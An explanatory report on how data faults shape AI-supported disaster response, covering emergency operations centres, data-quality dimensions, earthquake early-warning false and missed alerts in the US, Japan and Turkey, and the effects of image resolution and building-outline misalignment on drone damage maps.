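# How data quality limits AI-supported decisions in disaster response

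## What information does disaster response run on, and what does AI do with it?

Disaster response means saving people, property and the environment while a hazard is striking or about to strike. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) follows the US government in treating response as over once the immediate threat has passed and an initial damage assessment is complete. Fire services, hospitals, power companies, charities and local officials all take part. They work from information about a situation that keeps changing, and some of that information now passes through artificial intelligence (AI) software, which picks out patterns in readings, pictures or text and turns them into a warning, a map, a ranking or a summary. Faults in the input carry through to the output, so a drifting gauge, a shadow across a roof in a photograph or a road report from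 yesterday can each produce an entry that looks reliable to someone who has ten minutes to make a decision.

### The first day in an emergency operations centre

In a large flood or earthquake, the officials who coordinate the response work from an emergency operations centre (EOC), which may be a room or an online workspace. They usually leave directing the crews to incident command, which runs operations at the scene. *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2019), a US training course, separates incident command from policy and coordination, which it assigns to the EOC. *Emergency Operations Center (EOC) Skillsets User Guide* (2020), from the US federal disaster agency FEMA, lists what EOC staff typically do: they collect, analyse and share information, find and track resources, coordinate plans and, in some places, set policy. For example, an incident commander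 at a breached levee decides where to send the boats on hand, while the EOC decides whether the next two boats go to that levee or to a cut-off nursing home across the county.

Some disaster response decisions lose their value within hours. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, name three: when to order an evacuation, where to send rescue teams, and how to get supplies around blocked highways. To make them, staff have to know which roads are closed, which shelters are full and where the injured are, and the answers change through the day. Waiting for clearer information is often the worse choice. Jayawardene, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *The role of data and information quality during disaster response decision-making*, cite research on severe weather to argue that failing to decide quickly can be far worse than making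 a prompt but somewhat suboptimal decision.

The EOC receives a mixture of information on that first day. River gauges, seismometers and weather stations send measurements, while satellites, drones and roadside cameras send images. Members of the public call, text and post on social media, and utilities report which lines are down. Crews and neighbouring agencies send situation reports, which *EOC Management and Operations* (2012), another US training manual, defines as documents containing confirmed or verified information on who, what, where and how. Confirmation takes time, so these reports are likely to be scarcer than the other information in the early hours.

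Emergency managers most often say that sorting incoming information is the hardest part of their job. For *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) asked officials from 14 US states, counties, cities and towns, and large and small places gave much the same answer. One rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". A county official complained, "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026". There may be very few people to do this work. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have one full-time employee or none, and 56% of the local respondents to Argonne National Laboratory's *EM Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) had other official duties.

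### Four kinds of tool

Jensen and colleagues at the research organisation RAND counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. About half serve the response phase, and most cover only a small part of a task. The products that matter most for response are easier to tell apart by their inputs and outputs than by the AI technique they use.

An automatic alert system monitors measurements or images and issues a warning when they cross a threshold or begin to resemble an earlier disaster. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes a flood project in Bangladesh. Its developers combined past rainfall records with floodplain maps and trained a model to flag districts where the rain resembled the rain before previous floods. The model did not predict the depth of the water. Utkar reports that officials sometimes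 began discussing preparations several days earlier than they otherwise would have. Utkar writes for Omdena, the company credited with the tools pictured in the article, so this account of the benefits comes from an interested party. Jensen and colleagues found that AI in alerting systems tends to detect the hazard or draft the message, while fixed rules still handle most of the delivery to phones and sirens.

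Damage mapping uses images, commonly one set from before the disaster and one from after, to give each building a damage label, such as "minor damage" or "destroyed". Drone images, which systems such as CLARKE use, show more detail than satellite images but cover smaller areas. Developers train the models on images of buildings that people have already labelled. Labels are judged against ground truth, the building's actual condition, which in practice usually means what an on-site inspector records.

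A false positive is a label that marks damage where there is none. According to Utkar, models mistake shadows, debris and changes in vegetation for structural damage. A false negative is damage that the model misses. Both terms also apply to alerts, where a false positive is an alarm raised when there is no fire and a false negative is a fire that triggers no alarm. The consequences of the two errors usually differ, since a false positive may waste a crew's time, while a false negative may mean that no crew is sent.

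Prioritisation tools turn evidence of need from many sources into a score or ranking. Utkar describes forecasting tools that combine data on conflict, displacement, food security and environmental conditions, so that analysts can compare regions on one scale and see where pressures are growing. Other tools extract the location, urgency and type of need from individual emails, situation reports and posts, so that a coordinator can read the likely emergencies first.

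Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and generate new text. Jensen and colleagues found assistants based on these models inside EOC software, where they summarise status boards, draft situation reports and answer questions in plain language. GANNET does related work with humanitarian reports. Because the output of these tools looks like finished staff work, the need to interpret it is less obvious to a duty officer than it is with a coloured dot on a map.

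### How widely responders use them

Products are much easier to count than users, and Jensen and colleagues could not observe which products agencies run. The most complete figures come from the Argonne survey, which covers only the US and measures access, meaning whether an agency has a technology in-house or can get it from someone else.

| Technology | State agencies | Local, over 500,000 people | Local, 50,000 to 500,000 | Local, under 50,000 |
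|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning systems | 100% | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| Decision-support software | 81% | 72% | 58% | 44% |
| Direct and remote sensing | 78% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| AI resources | 58% | 52% | 34% | 20% |

Warning systems are nearly everywhere, but that row counts any system for sending messages, whether or not it uses AI. Damage maps are made from remote sensing data, but an agency that can get satellite images does not necessarily run a damage model on them. Greenberg and Anderson heard of computer vision and incident detection mostly from large organisations (state agencies, national nonprofits, and populous counties and cities). Prioritisation seems the least established of the four in the US, as their participants mostly described matching needs with resources as something they would like AI to do. The AI tools participants named most often were language models, used for research,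 note-taking, translation and drafting. Some staff use them through personal accounts.

Access to AI is also much more common than use of it. Jensen and colleagues cite a Deloitte (2025) survey, with 42 responses from state and territory agencies and their stakeholders, which found that 79% of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning but were not yet using it. Both surveys are old by the standards of this technology. In RAND's podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), Jensen described anecdotal evidence that emergency managers have since begun experimenting in earnest. Her co-author Glen Woodbury added that some already use AI without knowing it, because vendors have built it into forecasting, mapping and translation tools. Use in late 2026 is therefore probably higher than the surveys suggest, but we can't tell from anecdotes how much higher.

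### Fitness for use

Buyers rarely see these tools work on the kind of data a disaster produces. Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, quotes Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, who warns that vendor demonstrations often rely on "controlled scenarios and clean data".

Data and information quality means fitness for use, or how well data suit the decision that somebody has to make with them. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a part is good if it does what the buyer needs. Jayawardene and colleagues give the example of an agency that reports an earthquake as magnitude 7.1 when geologists have determined that it was 7.3. The error may not matter to a team setting out to search collapsed buildings. But it might matter a good deal to somebody estimating a tsunami, because a difference of 0.2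 in magnitude means about twice the energy.

In earlier doctoral work, Jayawardene compared sixteen classifications of data quality from fields such as government, healthcare, banking and manufacturing. The classifications contained 189 distinct characteristics, which Jayawardene reduced to 33 and grouped into eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What it concerns | An example in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
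| Completeness | Whether anything necessary is missing | Sensors fail during an earthquake and leave holes in the map of shaking |
| Validity | Whether values keep to the agreed formats and ranges | A river gauge transmits a depth of minus two metres |
| Reliability and credibility | Whether the source is sound, objective and traceable | An anonymous post reports a collapsed bridge, and nobody can find the witness |
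| Accuracy | Whether values match reality, at the precision the task needs | An agency reports magnitude 7.1 for an earthquake of 7.3 |
| Currency | Whether data are fresh enough | A morning road map shows a route that floodwater cut at noon |
| Availability and accessibility | Whether the people who need data can get them in time | Crews at London's Grenfell Tower fire in 2017 lacked information about fire-safety deficiencies in the building |
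| Usability and interpretability | Whether people can understand and apply data in the form they receive | An emergency manager has to flip through a 120-page plan in the middle of an incident |
| Consistency | Whether one thing has one name, format and value throughout | Two agencies list the same shelter under different names, and the EOC counts its beds twice |

Improving one dimension of data quality can worsen another. Spending an hour tracing the witness to the collapsed bridge makes the report more credible but less current. The list of dimensions was developed in offices, where people usually have time for such checks. Jayawardene and colleagues doubt that it applies unchanged to disasters, so they go on to ask what responders do with information under pressure.

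### Situation awareness and the first workable action

Responders usually have neither the time nor the nearly complete information they would need to follow the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and choosing the best. Researchers on naturalistic decision making study how experienced people decide instead, and two of their models are directly relevant to data quality.

Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which grew out of aviation and military work, has three levels. The first is perception, which means noticing the relevant facts, such as that the river has passed the top of the levee. The second is comprehension, which means understanding those facts together. In this example, the water will cover the road behind the levee, which is the only way to the hospital. The third is projection, which means predicting what comes next, such as that ambulances have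 perhaps two hours before the water cuts off the hospital. Each level depends on the one before it, so if the levee reading never arrives, responders lose all three. Jayawardene and colleagues note that a novice may perceive as much as an expert and still struggle to understand what the facts mean together.

In an emergency operations centre (EOC), information is usually spread across different people. Pak and Mostafavi describe a mapping specialist who sees water rising near an electrical substation, field crews who report washed-out roads, and a regional centre that tracks shelter space. To see the whole situation, they have to combine what they know into a common operating picture, the shared view of events that agencies try to keep up to date.

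Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, developed to describe firefighters, explains how awareness becomes action. An experienced commander matches the scene to a known pattern, a mental model built up from earlier fires and training, and each pattern comes with a usual response. In the simplest case, the commander recognises the situation and acts. With a little more time, the commander first imagines carrying out the action and adjusts it. If the scene does not develop as expected, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders what kind of event this is. The commander takes the first action that seems workable and never compares several options side by side.

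The first alert, call or glimpse of the scene prompts the responder to retrieve one mental model from memory. Jayawardene and colleagues call this the stimulus function, and later information does not have it. The responder then uses the model to judge which later reports matter, sort them, and fill in what nobody has reported. The responder also draws goals and standard actions from it.

Suppose the first caller blames water in a street on a burst main, when a levee upstream has begun to give way. The duty officer has handled burst mains before, so she closes the street, rings the water company and expects the level to drop. The next calls, about wet basements and a stalled car, also fit a burst main. That explanation fails only when the water keeps rising after the company has shut the valve, and by then an evacuation has lost an hour. If the same mistaken call had come third, after two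 from people standing beside the levee, it would have looked odd and somebody might have checked it.

Jayawardene and colleagues list validity, credibility, accuracy, currency and availability as the quality dimensions for first alerts, but not completeness. This fits this reading, since a first alert can omit a lot and still help responders recognize the right pattern, as long as what it contains is true and arrives in time.

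The framework is a synthesis of existing literature, which its developers offer as an initial conceptual foundation for further research. They ran no experiment in which some responders received a wrong first report and others a correct one. Klein's model has firmer support, since researchers have observed recognition-primed decisions among firefighters, neonatal intensive care staff, chess players and military commanders. Those observations support the model's description of how experts decide, but they do not measure how much more damage a wrong first report does than a wrong fifth one. The framework also describes one person's thinking at a time, whereas an EOC decides as a group.

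### Five steps from the ground to the decision

Information about a disaster is collected, transmitted, processed and presented, and then someone makes a decision based on it. Each of these five steps can go wrong in its own ways.

Collection means taking a reading or photograph, or receiving a call. In the Bangladeshi flood project, rainfall stations covered the country unevenly and some historical records had gaps, so the model started with incomplete rainfall data. Transmission carries the data to the people and machines that need them. After Helene in 2024, the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Tropical Storm Helene After Action Review* listed an overloaded emergency radio network and too little satellite capacity among the state's problems. It also listed systems that could not exchange information across agencies, which contributed to a loss of situation awareness.

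Processing turns the raw material into a label, a score or a summary. AI tools are used at this stage, alongside staff who still retype figures by hand. A flood model's predictions, if it was trained on past monsoons, become less certain when the weather is unlike anything in its records. Presentation shows the result to a person on a map, a dashboard or a sheet of paper. A small-town official told Greenberg and Anderson about using several platforms to monitor different things, which leaves the official to combine the information mentally. Utkar warns that when a display doesn't show a model's confidence, teams may rely too heavily on its output or ignore it altogether. In the decision stage, the responder matches what they see to a pattern and acts.

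A fault can enter at any of these points, and a later step can hide it. For example, if a map colours every district without a rainfall warning green, a district with no working rain gauge looks the same as one with no rain.

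## How does a faulty reading become a false or missing alert?

Earthquake early warning systems go from collecting data to deciding whether to send an alert in a few seconds, and no duty officer checks the decision before the alert reaches phones. A bad reading that the software fails to catch therefore causes a false alarm, and people may receive no alarm if the software misjudges a real earthquake.

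### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. The P-wave travels faster and does little harm, while the slower S-wave causes stronger shaking. Instruments near the epicentre detect the P-wave, and an electronic alert can then reach people farther away before the S-wave does.

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington, takes in data from about 1,400 seismic stations. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turns these data into alerts. Once at least four stations have registered a P-wave, an algorithm called EPIC estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Two more algorithms refine the estimate as data accumulate, one using peak shaking and the other using satellite-positioning stations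 that measure how far the ground has moved. Another module calculates how strongly each area will shake on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, which describes shaking at one place rather than the size of the whole earthquake, as magnitude does. A decision module compares the results with fixed thresholds and publishes a message, typically four to six seconds after the earthquake begins if nearby stations are closely spaced.

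Whether a particular phone sounds depends on the thresholds for the service that delivers the alert.

| Alert | Minimum estimated magnitude | Area alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts (the US government's alerts to mobile phones) | 5.0 | Light shaking or more (MMI 4) |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | Weak shaking or more (MMI 3) |
| Android "Be Aware" | 4.5 | Weak shaking or more (MMI 3) |
| Android "Take Action" | 4.5 | Moderate shaking or more (MMI 5) |

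Low alert thresholds produce warnings that feel like mistakes. In June 2026, people in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord were warned of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in distant Mendocino County but felt very little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to the system's minimum delivery threshold, which is "weak" shaking.

A human check would use up the warning time. People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, cover and hold on, and delivery often takes several seconds more. If a seismologist took ten seconds to look at the traces, many people near the epicentre would get no warning.

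The first estimate therefore rests on very little data. In August 2026 a laboratory in Chengdu, the Institute of Care-Life, issued a magnitude 7.7 alert five seconds after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Sichuan. The estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that, according to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026). As a compromise, ShakeAlert alerts only places within 100 km of the earthquake's estimated location for the first five seconds, and the estimated magnitude often falls in that time. During an earthquake near Prattville, California, in 2023, it dropped from 6.4 to 5.5 in those five seconds, which spared Sacramento an unnecessary alert.

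All of this can run without machine learning. The ShakeAlert modules that McGuire and colleagues describe consist of physical formulas and fixed logic, and the Japan Meteorological Agency describes similar calculations in its own system. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses phones as sensors, also relies on classic signal-processing rules, although Google is adding AI forecasting models, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. The boundary between such systems and AI is loose, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists ShakeAlert's best-known false alarm as *Incident 1303*.

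### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), created automatically five minutes later, lists the predicted shaking: moderate in Carson City about 7 seconds after the message, light in Reno after about 12, and weak in Sacramento, 186 km away. The magnitude was high enough to trigger Wireless Emergency Alerts as well as alerts from the apps. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, and at least one television station reported the earthquake.

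The ground had not moved, and USGS quickly cancelled the warning. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, called it the system's first "through and through false alert" in an interview for KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. MyShake had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

Forty days after the alert, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reported that the software had interpreted data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as one earthquake. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres had produced false readings from three of them. The fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The first explanations did not hold up well. Officials had told KQED that at least four stations had detected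 ground motion, which suggested some physical disturbance near the sensors. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* had reported that scientists were considering an algorithm error.

For three of the five stations, then, the fault occurred during transmission, and the instruments may have been working properly. USGS does not explain how the communications fault affected the signals. It says that ShakeAlert had safeguards against such signals but that they "proved insufficient in this case". It calls the analysis preliminary, and no fuller technical report appears to have followed.

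### Why agreement between stations failed to protect

Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible defence against false alerts, because a truck passing one seismometer will not shake another 30 km away. But it depends on the stations failing independently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four stations has a 0.01 chance of giving a false reading in any given minute, and that faults at different stations are independent. The chance that all four give false readings in the same minute is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million, which is about once in 190 years.

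Now suppose three of the stations send their data through one link, which has a 0.001 chance of corrupting all three at once. A link fault and one bad reading from the fourth station are then enough to cause a false alert. The chance of both happening together is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which would mean about five false alerts a year. The shared link makes a false alert a thousand times more likely, even though the link fails less often than any single station.

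ShakeAlert issues far fewer than five false alerts a year, so the rates in this example are too high. The comparison still shows how five stations could be wrong together. Requiring a fifth station in the example would make both a shared fault and a coincidence a hundred times less likely, but the shared fault would still be a thousand times more likely than the coincidence. Waiting for another station would also delay the alert.

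EPIC also gives more weight to stations that have recorded the P-wave for longer, so one or two of the first four can dominate the magnitude estimate. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting makes the system more sensitive to stations with unusually large readings. USGS has not said whether it contributed to the figure of 5.9.

ShakeAlert also receives largely separate data from satellite-positioning stations, but these data could not have prevented the Nevada alert. In version 3, the positioning algorithm starts only after the seismic algorithms have reported an earthquake, and its magnitude estimate is used only if it is at least 7.0 and the seismic estimate is at least 6.0. It is meant to catch very large earthquakes that the seismic algorithms underestimate.

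### Other routes to a false alert in Japan

The Japan Meteorological Agency has published explanations of several errors, which show that faults can spread in different ways. Besides public warnings, the agency issues rapid forecasts that factories use to stop machinery. To save time, these forecasts can rely on a single station. The agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) reports that on 1 August 2016 a failing power supply at one station in Chiba made its output jump, and the system forecast the maximum level of shaking over a wide area. The estimated magnitude was 9.1, but no earthquake had occurred. A later agency paper, *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題*, reports that phone apps passed the forecast to ordinary users and that it disrupted some trains. Those users probably did not know that the forecast came from a single station.

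That October, noise at another station coincided with a real magnitude 5.3 earthquake in Chiba. The software treated the two as one event and placed a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off the coast of Mie, far to the southwest, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *10月20日11時49分頃の千葉県北東部を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). The agency published no shaking forecast because the estimated depth was 360 km, but some private providers used the published location and magnitude to calculate and send out their own forecasts.

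A rule for handling bad data can itself produce bad data. In August 2025 a magnitude 4.6 earthquake off central Japan briefly appeared as 6.4. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) traces the error to two seabed stations, each of which measures both velocity and acceleration. When the velocity readings went outside their permitted range, the software held the last velocity and acceleration values for several seconds.

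This system estimates magnitude from displacement, or how far the ground moves, which the software calculates by integrating acceleration twice. In real shaking, the acceleration keeps changing direction, so much of the movement cancels out, but a frozen reading keeps adding displacement in the same direction. An acceleration *a* held for *t* seconds adds a displacement of ½*at*², so even 0.01 metres per second squared adds 8 cm in four seconds. The software then calculates a magnitude that is much too high.

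On 16 October 2026, Japan's earthquake warning system issued a false alert, mainly because of a software fault. The system warns the public when it forecasts shaking of "lower 5" or above on the national scale, whose top level is 7. That day it forecast a 7, from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The real earthquake was magnitude 6.9, about 160 km beneath Kamchatka in Russia, and the strongest shaking anywhere in Japan was a 1, as Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reported. The warning set off millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026), and disrupted trains. Japan's weather agency withdrew it after eight minutes.

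News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports the agency's findings from November. A programming defect let the software use one epicentre to calculate magnitude and another to calculate shaking. A human error during a system update had also let the magnitude calculation include earthquake sources far from the stations, which the system should have excluded. A faint tremor can come from a small earthquake nearby or a huge one far away, so accurate readings combined with the wrong distance can produce an absurd magnitude.

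### Turkey, February 2023

Android phones contain accelerometers, the sensors used to rotate the screen when the phone turns. If a stationary phone detects a possible P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google. Google's servers compare signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). A Be Aware alert tells people to expect light shaking and does not override Do Not Disturb. A Take Action alert overrides Do Not Disturb, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm.

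At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. Google's alert system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so the earthquake released roughly 20,000 to 90,000 times as much energy as estimated. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent 469 Take Action alerts, although about 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

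The system also underestimated a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day, sending 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Nobody can say how many a louder alert would have saved, because many were asleep in buildings that collapsed and the warning would have been short.

Google later simulated the first earthquake with a revised algorithm. The simulation produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million quieter alerts for people farther away, the BBC reported.

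### Bad input or a badly tuned model?

Google published its explanation in *Science* in July 2025. In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) describe a network that detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years, and acknowledge limitations in its detection algorithms during the Turkish earthquakes. Press accounts of the paper name three causes, which arise in different parts of the system.

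Some phones were "noisy", meaning that ordinary movement made their readings hard to distinguish from those caused by an earthquake. Many of these phones also triggered late.

Other phones stopped providing useful data because the system's Be Aware alerts made them vibrate, and a vibrating phone could not properly sense the ground. This is also an input fault, but the first low estimate helped to cause it. That estimate led the system to send the weaker Be Aware alert, which kept some phones from supplying evidence that might have raised the estimate.

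The third cause was a time limit in the software. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the software stopped updating its estimate 10 seconds after first detecting an earthquake, a limit since extended to 30 seconds. A very large earthquake is still growing after 10 seconds. Google set the limit because every extra update gave a few stray readings another chance to trigger a huge false alert. The limit therefore reduced the risk of false alerts but increased the risk of missing alerts for very large earthquakes.

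The rerun suggests that tuning mattered a lot. If it replayed the signals that phones sent that morning, those signals contained enough information to identify a dangerous earthquake. But Google revised the algorithm with this earthquake in mind, so its success here is only weak evidence that it would work on the next one.

A better test came in April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff, found that Be Aware alerts did well, with an estimated 90% true positives, 9% false negatives and 1% false positives by population. The louder Take Action alerts failed almost completely. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but only 117,000 of them could have received a Take Action alert, and it came 7 to 18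 seconds after the shaking reached them. Most of the others had already received the quieter Be Aware alert.

The magnitude error this time was small, with the final alert areas based on an estimate of 6.04 instead of 6.2, but it made the predicted zone of moderate shaking too small to cover the inland areas that needed alerts. A small error in any estimate can have this effect when a threshold determines who gets a loud alert. People just outside the alert area don't get one, and in a densely populated region there may be millions of them.

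ShakeAlert had a similar failure during the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California in 2019. McGuire and colleagues attribute it to late data from seismic stations and to software that gave too much weight to the EPIC algorithm, which used only the first four or five seconds of P-wave data from each station. This weighting would have kept the magnitude estimate below 7.1 even if every reading had arrived on time. None of the measured sites with the most severe shaking could have received a usable warning.

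### The cost of each error

Settings that reduce missed alerts increase false alerts, and vice versa, so ShakeAlert's developers score new software on two measures. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that get at least 10 seconds of warning. The second is roughly the share of Wireless Emergency Alerts that go to places where noticeable shaking follows. Software that alerted the whole West Coast at every tremor would score very well on the first measure but very poorly on the second.

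McGuire and colleagues found that ShakeAlert could raise its minimum magnitude for alerts to about 5.5 without harming its performance in large earthquakes. Waiting for a forecast of MMI 5 instead of MMI 4 would do much more harm, because it would sharply reduce warning times. Neither change would have prevented the false alert in Carson City, where the system estimated a magnitude of 5.9 and forecast MMI 5 for an earthquake that did not happen.

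The usual argument against false alerts is that people stop listening. McGuire and colleagues write that the effects of this "alert fatigue" are not yet well understood for earthquake warnings, and the available surveys are fairly reassuring. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who received an Android alert but felt no earthquake still found it very helpful. In the Marmara study, timely alerts were associated with greater trust in future ones. But people chose whether to answer these surveys, and those who had switched alerts off in annoyance would not have received the questions. People's approval of one alert also doesn't show whether they will take cover at the next. An alert for shaking too weak to notice also differs from an alert for an earthquake that never happened, which ShakeAlert has issued only once.

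Officials reacted more sharply than the surveyed users. Six days after the Nevada alert, five members of Congress wrote to USGS that the alert had "caused confusion among emergency managers and the public". They asked what checks ShakeAlert makes on anomalous readings before it alerts the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

A missed alert attracts less scrutiny, because people who receive nothing may not know that they should have been alerted. BBC journalists spent months looking in the Turkish earthquake zone for anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake, and found nobody. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system "performed well", but did not publish the numbers until 2025. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated by the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that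 governments might trust the phone system too much and decide, "Google's doing it, so we don't have to".

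## How do faults in aerial images change a damage map?

An aerial damage map takes minutes or hours to make, so someone has time to check it before it goes out, which isn't possible with an earthquake alert. But making the map takes more steps, and a fault in an early step can change the labels on dozens of buildings. The best-documented case is CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University that labels damage to buildings and roads in drone images. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe what went wrong when Florida used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. They found no earlier case of emergency managers using a damage model on drone images during a real response.

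### From the flight to the spreadsheet

A drone flies over a neighbourhood and photographs it from directly above. Mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The software rotates, stretches and shifts the photographs to make them fit, so a house can appear slightly away from its true position.

The next step is to lay building outlines over the image. CLARKE normally takes these outlines from a public Microsoft dataset, which software drew from satellite images, and it doesn't label buildings that have no outline. One outline can also cover many homes. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a large apartment complex.

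The model then labels the damage. The version that Florida used in 2024 assigned a damage category to each pixel, then added up the pixels inside each building's outline to give the building one label. The categories come from the Joint Damage Scale: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed, plus "un-classified". The model learned them from *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), a collection of drone images from ten US disasters in which 130 people labelled more than 21,000 buildings. Reviewers checked each label individually and then again as a committee.

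Finally, a data manager reviews the results and sends them to emergency managers as maps, tables or pictures. The data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact with each other or with the drone crew, so an emergency manager may not know that the crew flew early in the morning, when long shadows can lead the model to mislabel intact buildings.

### Eighteen minutes of computing, a day of waiting

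CLARKE processed four sets of images in 2024. A Florida task force collected three of them with the same model of drone. The fourth came from a crewed aircraft over Pennsylvania, where the remnants of Debby had caused floods.

| Place | Storm | Ground covered by one pixel | Size of the files sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida | Debby | 4.51 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania | Remnants of Debby | 9 to 11 cm | 456 GB |
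| Mayo, Florida | Helene | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida | Helene | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

Agencies chose where to fly in Florida for their own reasons, without planning around the model. The researchers used whatever suitable images the flights produced.

Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that a model assessed damage to 415 buildings in Florida from drone images in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds per building. The images reached the model about a day after the researchers heard that a crew had collected them, so doubling the model's speed would have cut the total time by only about nine minutes.

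The drone crews in Florida relied on Starlink satellite internet and FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services, and other operational work took priority over sending images. They carried one Helene map to emergency managers by hand, so the model could not process it until the crews had left the field. In Pennsylvania, the researchers had to download hundreds of gigabytes through a web browser. These delays made up most of the data-to-decision time, which is the time from collecting the data to giving the decision-maker something usable.

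### How a slow connection left Dekle Beach without labels

The field team shrank the Dekle Beach map to about 15 megabytes to get it out faster. A roof 10 metres square would cover about 1,600 pixels in the shrunken map, compared with about 367,000 in the Mayo map. The model had learned from drone images, which usually have pixels of 2 to 5 cm. A tarpaulin two metres wide would span more than 50 pixels in a typical training image but only about eight in the shrunken map.

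Shrinking the image was reasonable because emergency managers got to see it sooner, and a person can still see in the smaller version that a building has partly collapsed. However, the smaller version was unfit for the model.

The researchers judged the model's labels for Dekle Beach invalid and withheld them, so managers had images of the place but no assessment of each building. The total of 415 buildings seems to include those at Dekle Beach, since the reported data volume for Helene equals the Mayo and Dekle Beach files combined. If so, the researchers had usable labels for only about 370 buildings.

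Once the drone crews had left, the researchers obtained the full-size image and ran the model again. The new label differed from the old one for 82.6% of the buildings, which matches 38 of the 46 on the map. Two sets of labels drawn at random from five equally likely categories would disagree 80% of the time. This level of disagreement does not prove that the model's labels were random, because a model that rated every building one grade too high would disagree with the original labels 100% of the time. But anyone who had received the first set of labels would have known very little about the second.

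The slow connection meant the image was too coarse to produce usable damage labels. A person who knew the model caught the problem at the end. Without that check, managers could have received a list of 46 buildings, each with an unusable label.

The same model of drone produced both the finest and the coarsest map, so developers can't solve the problem of varying resolution by designing for a particular drone. Resolution also affects people who label damage by eye, and *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) documents disagreement between labels from satellite and drone images.

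### Outlines that miss their buildings

Even on a full-size image, an outline can lie partly beside its building. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, trace the problem to five sources. The satellite image may be slightly out of place, and the person or software drawing the outline may add an error. Satellite images are also coarser than drone images, so an outline that fits well on one can look loose on the other. Finally, errors in the drone's GPS and in stitching its images together shift the building's position in the drone image.

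Across 51 drone maps from nine disasters, the average outline was about 82 pixels, or 2.8 metres, away from its building. If an outline is shifted 2.8 metres sideways from a house 10 metres square, about 28% of the area inside it is lawn, driveway or the neighbour's roof. The model uses those pixels to label the house, so debris on the lawn could make an intact house look damaged.

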